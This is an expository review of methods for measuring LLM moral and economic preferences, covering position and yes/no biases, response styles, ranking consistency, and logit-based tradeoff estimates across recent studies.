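AI models often give the same answer when they receive the same prompt twice, so random sampling explains little of their apparent inconsistency. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten models, in 23 configurations that allowed different amounts of reasoning, to rate two possible courses of action in each of 20 moral dilemmas. The rating question for each course had 12 versions, which differed in wording, scale length and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". A model with a settled view should give equivalent ratings in all 12. In the median configuration, chance differences between repeats accounted for only 9.8% of the variance across versions, and the form of the question accounted for the rest.

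The form of a question often affects a model's answers systematically. A model that leans towards answering "A" will probably do so again, so a researcher can measure the lean and correct for it. An analysis that omits the lean counts it as error, which makes the model look erratic.

### Position lock

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to apply a rule consistently or show mercy. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, A or B, and the two options swapped letters for half of the answers. This swap, called counterbalancing, stops a preference for one letter from looking like a preference for one option.

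Reversing the order of the options in half the trials also hides a model's preference for a position. A model that always answers B chooses mercy whenever mercy is option B and consistency whenever consistency is option B, so its record shows the same even split as that of a model that finds the two options equally good. Won and colleagues call this position lock, meaning that the model gives the same answer letter whatever the options say. They compare it to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 40 times.

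A partial lock looks like a low scale parameter. Suppose the steady evacuation model also leans towards answer A, which adds 3 to its log-odds of choosing A. Without the lean, its log-odds of preferring the plan with few casualties and a high cost to the plan with many casualties and a low cost are 1. With the lean, it picks the first plan 98% of the time when that plan is A and 12% of the time when it is B, an average of 55%. The erratic model, which has no lean, also averages 55%, so a researcher who pooled the two orders would see no difference between the two models on this question. Majority voting in a single order would not help either, because the steady model's majority answer is A in both orders.

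Analysing the two orders separately does help. Averaging their log-odds, (4 − 2)/2, gives the true value, 1, and a logit model with an extra term for answer position does essentially the same calculation. The correction fails when the model gives the same letter every time in both orders. If it answers B in all 40 trials, we can infer only that its lean towards B is stronger than its preference.

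Won and colleagues examine an index that an auditor might take for strength of conviction. For each dilemma, the index is twice the distance between 50% and the share of answers that favour one option. Its average over dilemmas is 1 for a model that always picks the same option in a given dilemma and 0 for one that always splits evenly. They count a dilemma as locked if the letter the model picks most often is the same in both orders of the options. The index and the frequency of locked dilemmas both changed greatly with how they accessed the model.

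| Model and access | Index | Share of dilemmas locked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, subscription command-line client | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct programming interface | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct interface, reasoning enabled | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, client with a limited token budget | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct interface, reasoning enabled | 0.63 | 0.22 |

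An auditor would report that DeepSeek has no moral leanings if they used the first client, and fairly firm ones if they used the direct interface. Won and colleagues claim only that the lower figures reflect the option letters instead of the models' values, not that the higher figures are the models' true values.

Reasoning cannot fully explain Opus's results, because its index nearly doubled between the first two rows, and reasoning was off in both. Even with reasoning enabled at maximum effort, Opus used it on only 18% of the prompts. The hidden instructions that a client adds to each request probably matter too. When Won and colleagues added a typical set of these instructions to the direct interface, Opus's choice probabilities changed by 17 percentage points on average.

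Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986. Won and colleagues warn that this is partly structural. Because a locked dilemma yields a split near 50:50, it adds almost nothing to the index, and a model with 61% of its dilemmas locked can hardly score above 0.39. The correlation would be strongly negative whatever the models valued. How firmly a model chooses on the remaining dilemmas can vary freely, and there the index was 0.62 for Opus and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 5. Those figures are probably a little high, since a dilemma is less likely to be locked when the preference is strong.

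Chance also produces some apparent locks. A model with no preference and no letter bias would give the same majority letter in both orders on about a third of the dilemmas, or six of the 18. DeepSeek did so on all 18 and Opus on 11, which is clearly more than chance would produce. Sonnet's nine are not clearly above chance, and Won and colleagues leave its case undecided.

Most disagreements in direction, where two models fall on opposite sides of 50%, remain. As the evacuation example shows, a lean of equal strength in both orders pulls the average towards 50% but never past it, so it can hide a preference without reversing it. Opposite choices made up 73% to 88% of the total distance between Grok-3's answers and those of five of the other models, although the intervals are wide (38% to 92% in one case) because there were only 18 dilemmas. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten dilemmas,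 even counting only those where both were at least 10 points from an even split.

Part of that disagreement may come from the language of the test. Translating the original Korean prompts into English reversed GPT-5.5's choice on five dilemmas and Grok-3's on three. Some of these were probably already close to 50%. Still, a researcher comparing two models should first check how often translation changes each model's choice.

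Scoring software can also make a model's choices look softer or more locked than they are. Won and colleagues' program at first accepted any A or B anywhere in a reply as an answer. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, but the program extracted letters from those replies, which made the dilemma look locked. A separate parsing fault gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an index of 0.11, which rose to 0.80 when they collected the answers again.

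Labels had already affected results in the Moral Machine experiments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced Takemoto's early results for Llama 2 7B almost exactly and then replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model's decisions changed, and some of its apparent preferences reversed. They also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the characters unevenly between the two labels, so a bias toward "Case 1" could look like a preference about whom to save. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several attributes. If the same imbalance carried over into the later 52-model study, it could account for some of the sign reversals there, because label bias can reverse the measured direction of an effect when the labels aren't counterbalanced.

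### Separating the verdict from the word

A model may answer "yes" to a yes/no question because of its judgement, a bias towards the word "yes", or a bias towards the first option, which is often "yes". Asking both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" can show that a model says no to both, but not whether the word "no" or its position is responsible. Huang's crossed design varies the question and the order of the options separately. Half of the questions ask about approval and half about opposition, and within each half the instruction ends in either "yes or no" or "no or yes".

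In each dilemma, one course follows cost–benefit reasoning by breaking a moral rule or causing harm for a greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when "yes" expresses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. A model that ignores the form of the question has p₊ = p₋. The bias is

b = p₊ − p₋

and it runs from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). With its reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, which implies −0.49 when "no" came first. Half the sum of the two, −0.70, is the pull of the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, is the pull of the last place in the list. Any single yes/no question would have told a researcher very little about this model's morals.

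Replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels ("A" for yes, "B" for no, and the reverse) exposes another bias, a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a yes/no bias of only −0.08, but its tendency to affirm was +0.42. An audit that just flipped the question would have passed the model. But the larger figure depends on wording. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of exchanging "approve" for "oppose", it fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero.

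### Susceptibility and decisiveness

A small average bias can mean that a model resists the wording, or that the dilemmas were too easy for wording to matter. To tell these apart, Huang fits a curve with two parameters:

p₊ = F((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = F((θ − m)/s), where F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The stance, θ, is the model's average acceptability rating for the cost–benefit course minus its average rating for the alternative, on a scale from −1 to +1. Framing susceptibility, m, is how far the form of the question shifts the stance. Decisiveness, s, is the width of the zone in which the model wavers, so a *small* s means a decisive model. s works like the inverse of the scale parameter α, except that it uses the model's own ratings instead of the analyst's equation.

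Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On a dilemma where θ is 0.1, the model endorses the cost–benefit course 82% of the time in one form and 38% in the other. Where θ is 0.8, the figures are 99% and 95%. The model is equally susceptible in both dilemmas, but its answers change much less in the second. Among the real models, GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near its tipping point on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the answer word (m = −0.03), which is decent evidence of resistance. Gemini 3 Flash also had small average biases, but only three dilemmas were close enough to its tipping point to test its resistance.

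The fitted s ranged from 0.03 for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning to 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off. Every model ran at temperature 1, so temperature cannot explain the spread. Huang checked the role of sampling in two open-weight models, whose answer probabilities are accessible. Their choices matched those probabilities nearly as closely as sampling at temperature 1 should, yet s was 0.27 and 0.30. Most of the inconsistency was therefore already in the probabilities before the software drew an answer.

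The top of that range is probably bias that looks like noise. Huang fits the curve twice for each configuration, once for the answer word and once for the printed position. For Sonnet 4.5, s was 0.39 in the first fit and 0.95 in the second. The second fit averages over "approve" and "oppose", and this model answers those two forms very differently. With the word fit's parameters (m = −0.88, s = 0.39) and a stance of 0.5, the two forms give 97% and 27%, which average 62%. A curve with no word bias would need an s of about 1 to give 62%, which is close to the fitted 0.95. The calculation is rough, because Huang cautions that the size of m is unreliable for this configuration. In configurations with little bias of either kind, such as GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the two fits give almost the same s.

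Without the position fits, s still varies roughly fourteenfold, from 0.03 to 0.39. Comparing these values across models requires caution because θ, like any rating, depends on how much of the scale a model uses, and halving that range halves both m and s. The ratio m/s avoids this problem, but it expresses the bias in units of the model's own noise, which reintroduces the original confound.

The curve also predicts average word bias better than word bias in individual dilemmas. Using parameters from the original dilemmas, Huang predicted how Claude Haiku 4.5 would respond to ten new ones before looking at its choices. The predicted average word bias was −0.44 and the actual average was −0.49, but the correlation between predicted and actual word bias across individual dilemmas was only 0.20.

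### Response styles in ratings

Rating scales avoid answer letters, but models can also favour one end of a scale. Personality questionnaires check for this by mixing statements such as "I worry about things" with reversed ones such as "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5, an anxious person might answer 4 and 2, while someone who agrees with everything might answer 4 and 4. Half the difference between the answers (first minus second), added to the midpoint of 3, estimates the trait (4 for the first person, 3 for the second). The average of the two answers, minus 3, estimates the response bias (0 for the first person, 1 for the second).

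Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this to 56 models and 20,993 people who had answered a 300-item personality inventory. People who agreed more with the anxious statements agreed less with the calm ones (a correlation of −0.82), whereas models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with the other (+0.68). Across five personality traits, response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people.

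These shares depend on how much the traits vary as well as on the size of the bias. The models' trait estimates were all close to the midpoint, so even a moderate bias would account for the larger share. The bias was also smaller in the ten proprietary models than in the open ones, matching the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Among the 46 open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. Personality scores also don't directly measure tradeoffs. But a study that asks models to rate how much they care about each of ten values, with no reversed statements, cannot separate priorities from a tendency to give high numbers.

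In Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, a different design shows that real differences remain after the removal of such habits. Ten open-weight models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, including morality, emotional tone and association with gender, for a total of 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + residual

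The word term measures the models' shared view of each word. The model term measures each model's general tendency to rate high or low. The interaction term measures individuality, the target of the study, as a model's departure from the consensus on a particular word after allowing for its general tendency. Five repeats of each question made it possible to separate individuality from random variation. On average, the shared view accounted for 32.1% of the variance and individuality for 16.9%. Individuality's share ranged from 4.8% for emotional tone to 34.0% for gender association.

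The equation removes a constant lean but not a difference in range. If one model spreads its ratings more widely than the others, the equation counts its departures, which are largest for extreme words, as individuality. A calculation from the average shares suggests that this is a minor problem. A standard deviation of 20% around the mean in the models' ranges would produce only about 1.3 of the 16.9 percentage points, and it would take a standard deviation of about 73% to produce all of them.

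Each model's departures on one quality were also 1.7 to 3.4 times easier to predict from its own departures on the other 13 than from another model's. Random error would not produce that pattern. Whether these differences affect decisions is unknown, since rating a word is much easier than choosing between two harms. The two studies are compatible, because models can differ reliably on thousands of separate items while their average scores on a short questionnaire mostly reflect response style.

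### Whether the choices form a ranking

Comparing weights assumes that the choices fit some ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested this with seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. At each of six levels of severity, they took one short description of a violation of each principle. They then paired these descriptions in all 21 possible ways and asked the models which violation in each pair was worse. With two presentation orders and five models, this gave 60 choice sets, each with 21 first-token probabilities.

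They tested each set against three stochastic models, which allow a chooser with an orderly set of values to vary in its answers.

| Stochastic model | Requirement | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking exists, and in every pair the choice follows it at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| High certainty | One ranking exists, and in every pair the choice follows it at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
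| General random utility | Each choice may follow a different ranking, drawn at random from a fixed mixture | 13 of 60 |

Under the random utility model, for any three violations x, y and z, the probability of choosing x over y plus that of choosing y over z cannot exceed that of choosing x over z by more than 1. A chooser that always picks x over y and y over z must therefore always pick x over z. If it picks x over z only half the time, it passes the weak utility test but fails this one.

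Low consistency can explain only the failures of the high certainty test, because a logit model with one fixed value per violation passes the other two tests at any scale above zero. Still, 36 passes are far more than chance would give. If the direction of each of the 21 choices were random, only about one set in 400 would fit a single ranking. A single choice in the wrong direction can also make a set fail, even if its probability is 49%. GPT-5.2 was the most orderly, with ten of its 12 sets passing the weak test and six passing the strict one.

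Position bias can make a model's rankings inconsistent even when its values are stable. Suppose three violations have values of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on the log-odds scale, the milder one always comes first, and the model adds 1 to whichever comes first. It then judges the first violation worse than the second and the second worse than the third, but the third worse than the first. Reversing the order removes this cycle and gives the correct ranking. This may explain some of the failures, since reversal alone changed whether a set passed the weak test in eight of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's blocks, it moved physical harm from worst to second least bad.

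When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the random utility tests. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad, as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any of the 12 sets, which Wasson and colleagues call an aggregation artifact.

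Averaging across sets can produce a ranking that the model followed in none of them. For example, in one set a model might pick A over B 90% of the time, A over C 90% and B over C 60%, which ranks them A, B, C. In another, it might pick C over B 90% of the time, and B over A and C over A 60% each, which ranks them C, B, A. The averages are 65% for A over B, 65% for A over C and 65% for C over B, which gives the ranking A, C, B. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards 50%, which makes the random utility test easier to pass. With three options, any set of pairwise probabilities between one third and two thirds will pass. Gemini failed the test in all 12 sets but passed it on the averages.

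The average ranking still has some meaning. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 sets that had a ranking, which suggests a real tendency. Part of it may be due to severity, because human raters judged the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts at every level. An exact match between sets is a strict test, because each set used different descriptions and seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways. Averaging over the two orders is also a sensible way to cancel position bias. But it would be a mistake to treat the average as a rule that the model applies to each decision.

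All five models answered without reasoning, because the method reads the first token and a reasoning model would output its reasoning before its choice. The results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

### Are there stable weights to compare?

These experiments support a more radical criticism of the comparisons than that models differ in scale. On some tasks, some models may have no stable weights for a statistical correction to recover. Wasson and colleagues argue that researchers should establish that a model's choices have a structure before asking whether its values match ours. Seror's finding that only seven of 39 models passed a consistency test also supports this criticism, as do the low agreement between versions of a dilemma in Lee's study and the reversals that Oh and Demberg produced by changing a label.

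Huang's results are the best reply, because the models' graded ratings were fairly coherent despite the large biases in their yes/no answers. One randomly chosen version of the rating question preserved most of the ordering of the dilemmas in every configuration, including those with reasoning off. The ratings also avoid much of the bias that Meyer and colleagues found. Huang subtracts the rating of one course of action from that of its alternative and reverses the scale in half of the questions, which cancels any general tendency to give high numbers.

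Answers in the models' own words agreed with the ratings. Huang asked the models what they would do, without giving them options, and had two other models classify each reply. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed with each other 99.3% of the time and never assigned the same reply to opposite courses of action. Across dilemmas within each configuration, the free-text stance had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance in the ratings. It had the same median correlation with the stance in the forced-choice answers, once Huang had averaged those over the opposing forms. The averaging was needed because the forced-choice answers were biased, so no single question revealed the stance.

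Some differences between models also persisted across formats. In one dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash rated the cost–benefit course at +0.99, while the average for the other models was strongly negative. It rated the course acceptable whether high or low numbers meant acceptable, argued for the same position in its explanations, and chose the same course in free text. Neither noise nor response style plausibly explains this.

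The reply has limits. Huang and Wasson and colleagues tested different models, so the contrast between their results may partly reflect the models instead of the formats. The 20 dilemmas are well known, and a model may have absorbed the usual answers in training. A consistent stance on each dilemma also doesn't establish that a model has stable weights. Stable weights imply that the model would trade lives against money, or loyalty against fairness, at a similar rate in a new case. Testing this requires an experiment that varies those attributes and estimates the rate in more than one format. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, had no measurable preferences through one client and fairly firm ones through another, so anyone claiming that a model lacks stable weights should name the client, the prompt and the reasoning setting.

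## Choice models fitted to AI decisions with a separate term for precision

Some researchers fit an explicit choice model to an AI model's decisions and estimate precision (also called the scale parameter) along with the weights. Choices identify only the product of precision and the weights, so each study has to set one quantity in advance, such as one of the weights or their total. Which quantity a study sets determines which of its results can be compared across AI models.

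### One value for each option

The simplest of these models ignore attributes and give each option a single rating. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their ratings. One small experiment used it to compare GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose between two tasks at a time from a set of twelve, ranging from composing a poem to planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. Each task's rating had the same sign for both AI models, but some ratings differed greatly in size between them.

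The analysis set the rating of "Do nothing" to zero. This fixes the zero point, but each AI model's ratings are still measured in units of its own noise. As with the two evacuation models, a difference in consistency alone would multiply every rating by the same positive factor, so plotting one AI model's ratings against the other's would give a straight line through zero. Departures from that line beyond sampling error would point to different priorities or to some other distortion. The answer format could cause such a distortion, because the ratings also changed when the AI models had to give a structured answer instead of free text.

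Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a more flexible model to 23 AI models of the time, including GPT-4o. They asked which of two states of the world each AI model would prefer, using a list of 500 outcomes such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Their Thurstonian model treats the value of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with its own mean, μ, and variance, σ²:

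P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each outcome now has its own precision, instead of the AI model having a single precision for all outcomes. If both variances are 0.5, a difference of 1 between the means gives a choice probability of 84%. If one variance rises to 3.5, the probability falls to 69%.

An outcome's fitted variance reflects anything that makes comparisons with that outcome hard to predict. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers, so an AI model that chose the same letter both times (a position lock) looks evenly split. The fit can accommodate this by moving the two means closer together or by raising a variance. Vague wording can also raise the variance, and so can a value that changes with the alternative. A large variance therefore doesn't establish that the AI model is unsure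 what the outcome is worth.

As in the logit, the overall scale of the utilities is set by convention. Mazeika and colleagues compared AI models by cosine similarity, which stays the same if all of one model's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number. More capable models had more similar utilities, possibly because they learned from overlapping data. But estimation error still lowers the measured similarity. If two models had identical utilities, centred on zero, and their estimates had independent errors, the expected cosine similarity would be about 0.67 if the error variance were half the variance of the utilities, and 0.91 if it were a tenth. The less capable models also made less coherent choices, so some of the apparent convergence may only reflect less noise in the more capable models' choices.

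The best-known result from this work is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

where N is the number of lives. A common scale cancels here too. If two countries have the same slope, a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power (difference in b)/a. A difference of 0.23 in b gives an exchange rate of 10 if a is 0.1, but only 3.2 if a is 0.2. An AI model that hardly responds to the number of lives will therefore show extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one country.

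### Return against risk

When options have measured attributes, the analyst can fix the weight of one attribute and express the others relative to it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve AI models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and standard deviation, both in per cent. The value of a portfolio is

V = return − ρ × (return² + standard deviation²)

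and the log-odds of choosing A over B are α(V_A − V_B). The weight of return is fixed at 1, so the scale, α, is simply the fitted coefficient on return. Risk aversion, ρ, is the size of the risk coefficient divided by the return coefficient, and the scale cancels from it.

Buchanan and Foster read the log-odds for the seven open-weight models directly from the internal scores each model assigns to "A" and "B". For the five proprietary models, they estimated the log-odds from repeated answers at a temperature of 1. They presented each pair in both orders to correct for letter bias.

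| AI model | Scale (α) | Risk aversion (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.011 |
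| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.009 |

The scale varies almost forty-fold across models and risk aversion about four-fold, so differences in raw coefficients mostly reflect differences in scale. Relative to return, Llama 3.1 8B gives risk about twice as much weight as Gemma 4 does. Gemma looks far more cautious in the raw coefficients because its risk coefficient (α × ρ) is more than ten times Llama's.

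Some of the differences in ρ lead to opposite choices. For example, suppose one portfolio has a 6% return and a 15% standard deviation, and another has a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. According to the fitted values, Qwen 3 8B picks the riskier one 63% of the time and Ministral 3 8B picks the safer one 61% of the time. A difference in scale alone could not produce this reversal.

The scale estimates are less useful for comparison because they depend on the choice of return as the unit. In that unit, Qwen 3 8B is about three times as consistent as Ministral. If Buchanan and Foster had fixed the weight of risk instead, Ministral would have appeared slightly more consistent than Qwen. This choice also links the table's two columns, because anything that weakens an AI model's response to return lowers α and raises ρ. AI models with a low α tend to have a high ρ (a rank correlation of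 about −0.7). These models may really be more cautious, or the formula may misrepresent how they treat return, although the formula accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, changes the odds between those two. In a logit model it should not. They summarize the result in an index that equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three. The change in log-odds is the scale α times the change in value, so the same change in value lowers the index more when α is higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.920 and Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which makes Gemma's preferences look much less stable. Converted back to value, however, the average scores correspond to a shift of about 4 percentage points of return for Llama and 2 for Gemma. This conversion is rough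 because it starts from averages, but it reverses the ranking, making Gemma the more stable of the two.

### Willingness to pay

Economists usually choose money as the unit. Willingness to pay for an attribute is

−(coefficient of the attribute) / (coefficient of price)

and the scale cancels as before. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three AI models choose hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The 240 pairs of rooms varied in price, from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night, and in six other attributes. The temperature was 0.

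They fitted a multinomial logit, which is the ordinary logit when there are two options, to each AI model separately. They rejected mixed logit because it describes a population of choosers with different weights, and each of their analyses covered one AI model with one prompt. That reason is good, but it would not apply to an analysis that pooled many personas or wordings.

The coefficients on standardized price were −1.17 for Llama 3.3 70B, −3.12 for GPT-4o and −13.25 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's coefficient for hotel club access was about five times Llama's (9.94 against 1.94), but Llama's willingness to pay for the club was more than twice Gemini's. The human figures below, in Hong Kong dollars, come from a 2015 study of hotel guests by Masiero and colleagues.

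| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

People would pay the most for the view, while all three AI models would pay the most for the club. A difference in scale cannot explain this, but the prompt's wording might. The prompt described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails but included almost no detail about the view. Cutting the club's description roughly halved what the AI models would pay for the club. Adding praise of the sunsets and the boats almost doubled what Gemini would pay for the view and more than quadrupled what the other two models would pay for it.

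Some figures also depend on which room comes first. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every pair, Llama's willingness to pay for the view fell from 511 to 193, while GPT-4o's rose from 116 to 365. A study that used only one order could therefore have ranked Llama above or below GPT-4o, depending on the order it used. Gemini's figure for the club was the lowest of the three models in both orders.

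Dividing by the price coefficient also means that a low weight on price raises every figure. Llama would pay at least about twice as much as Gemini for everything except a higher floor. We cannot tell from the data whether Llama gives more weight to comfort or less to money, since both would lead to the same choices.

Ratios become unusable when price hardly affects the choice. Reusens and colleagues told the AI models that the user was on a business trip and that the company would pay for everything. Gemini's willingness to pay for the club jumped to HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. For example, suppose the club's coefficient is 2 and the price coefficient is −0.02 per HK$1,000, with a standard error of 0.05. Willingness to pay is then HK$100,000, but it would be about HK$29,000 if the price coefficient were one standard error lower and about −HK$67,000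 if it were one standard error higher. A confidence interval for such a ratio has no upper limit. When the prompt also included three earlier choices of the more expensive room, Gemini's price coefficient became positive, and every willingness to pay turned negative. Reusens and colleagues treat that result as a failure of the method and do not interpret the values.

The analyst can avoid most of this by inverting the ratio. For Gemini, an extra HK$1,000 counted 1.2 times as much as club access without the business persona and 0.01 times as much with it. These numbers are easy to compare, and they show that price had almost stopped mattering. Ratios that leave out price are also informative. The persona barely changed the club's weight relative to the minibar's (from 5.1 to 4.9 times), but raised it relative to free cancellation's from 1.9 to 8.0 times.

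Perfectly consistent choices can leave the logit without a finite estimate. When told that the user was a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the fit keeps improving as the price coefficient grows. The choices give only a bound on the tradeoff, showing that even the smallest price difference (HK$400) outweighed every combination of comforts that appeared against it.

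The comparison also leaves out four smaller AI models for which the method failed. Reusens and colleagues dropped them because of poor fit, a strong preference for the first option or an apparent preference for higher prices.

### Preferences and mistakes in games

The logit formula allows for only one kind of mistake, which becomes rarer as the stakes grow. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to separate several kinds of mistake in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). Three open-weight AI models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) played three games against a scripted partner, and the prompt told them the partner's rule. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

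In the public goods game, contributing raises the players' joint earnings in most scenarios but costs the contributor. In the collective-risk game, the players may lose part of their money if their total contribution is too low. In the common-pool game, they draw on a resource that can collapse. The choices also change an environmental score, which never adds to anyone's earnings.

Abels and colleagues call their approach the Preference-Behavior Model. Its first part is a utility function:

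U = (1/10) × {θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E}

X is the AI model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the environmental score. The material weight, θ_m, is the importance of money, and the altruism share, θ_a, is the part of that weight that goes to the partner. The other two weights are for inequality and the environment. To fix the scale, Abels and colleagues require that

θ_m + |θ_eq| + θ_env = 1

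The choices identify only the altruism share and the two ratios θ_eq/θ_m and θ_env/θ_m, so these are the quantities to compare across AI models. The precision estimate depends on how the weights are scaled. If they sum to one, an AI model that splits its weight equally between money and the environment needs twice the precision of one that weights only money to respond as sharply to a difference in earnings.

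The second part describes how the AI model turns values into choices.

| Parameter | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Precision (α) | How closely choices follow the calculated values |
| Lapse rate (ε) | Share of choices made at random, whatever the values |
| Repetition bias (b) | Bonus or penalty for repeating the previous action |
| One-step planning (ω) | Share of decisions that ignore later rounds |
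| Discount factor (δ) | Weight of later rounds when the AI model does consider them |

With 11 possible actions, the probability of an action is

P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full + ω P_one] + ε/11

P_full comes from a logit over values that include the later rounds, and P_one comes from a logit over values from the current round alone. Both logits include precision and repetition bias.

Lapses and low precision can look identical on one question. Suppose two choosers each pick the better option 80% of the time when it is better by one unit. The first has low precision, with a scale of 1.39, and its rate rises to 98% when the gap is three units. The second guesses at random on 40% of questions and is otherwise perfect, so its rate stays at 80%. Telling them apart takes questions with both small and large gaps. Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times.

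Other explanations are harder to separate, because a low contribution may mean either that the AI model gives the partner little weight or that it ignores later rounds. Abels and colleagues estimate all the parameters jointly, so uncertainty about the mistakes carries over into the weights. They acknowledge that the separation is not unique, and it still depends partly on the assumed formulas and on prior distributions that favour consistent, far-sighted play.

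To vary the weights, they gave the AI models personas with stated priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then fitted the choice model on three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest. On every measure of accuracy in every game, the full model did better than a version that kept the weights at the persona's stated priorities and refitted only the mistakes. The kinds of mistake in the table therefore don't fully explain the AI models' departures from their instructions. The full model also generally predicted better than one that estimated the weights but assumed almost perfect choice. That comparison is less informative, because a nearly deterministic model incurs a huge penalty for each unexpected choice.

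Parameters fitted to one game also helped predict choices in another without refitting. They usually predicted choices at least as accurately as assuming a perfect player with the persona's stated priorities, but did slightly worse in a few cases, such as Qwen's transfers to the common-pool game. Parameters from the collective-risk game best predicted choices in the other two games. However, the transferred parameters include precision and habits as well as weights, so part of their success may come from predicting mistakes well.

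The estimated weights were also correlated across games, but the correlations are across personas, and an AI model told to care only about the environment should get a high environmental weight in every game, whatever its own priorities. Even with that instruction, the average environmental weight was 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in the collective-risk game and only 0.42 in the common-pool game.

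When the AI models had no persona, the results depended heavily on the type of task. Abels and colleagues gave the same models 15 preference tests, most of them standard in behavioural economics, in which the models divided money with a passive recipient or gave it to an environmental cause. All three models gave the recipient about half of the material weight in these tests, but gave the partner almost none in the games. They also gave the environment much more weight in the tests than in the games.

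Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from the tests to predict final-round choices in the games. Every AI model earned more for itself in every game than the tests predicted. Short-sightedness cannot explain this, because the final round has no future to plan for, and a difference in precision would not change the altruism share. The setting might matter. The AI models were told in the prompt that their partner was following a fixed rule, and they may have treated its earnings as unimportant. The gap in altruism between tests and games was far larger than any gap between the three AI models, so a comparison across AI models has to use the same kind of task for all of them.

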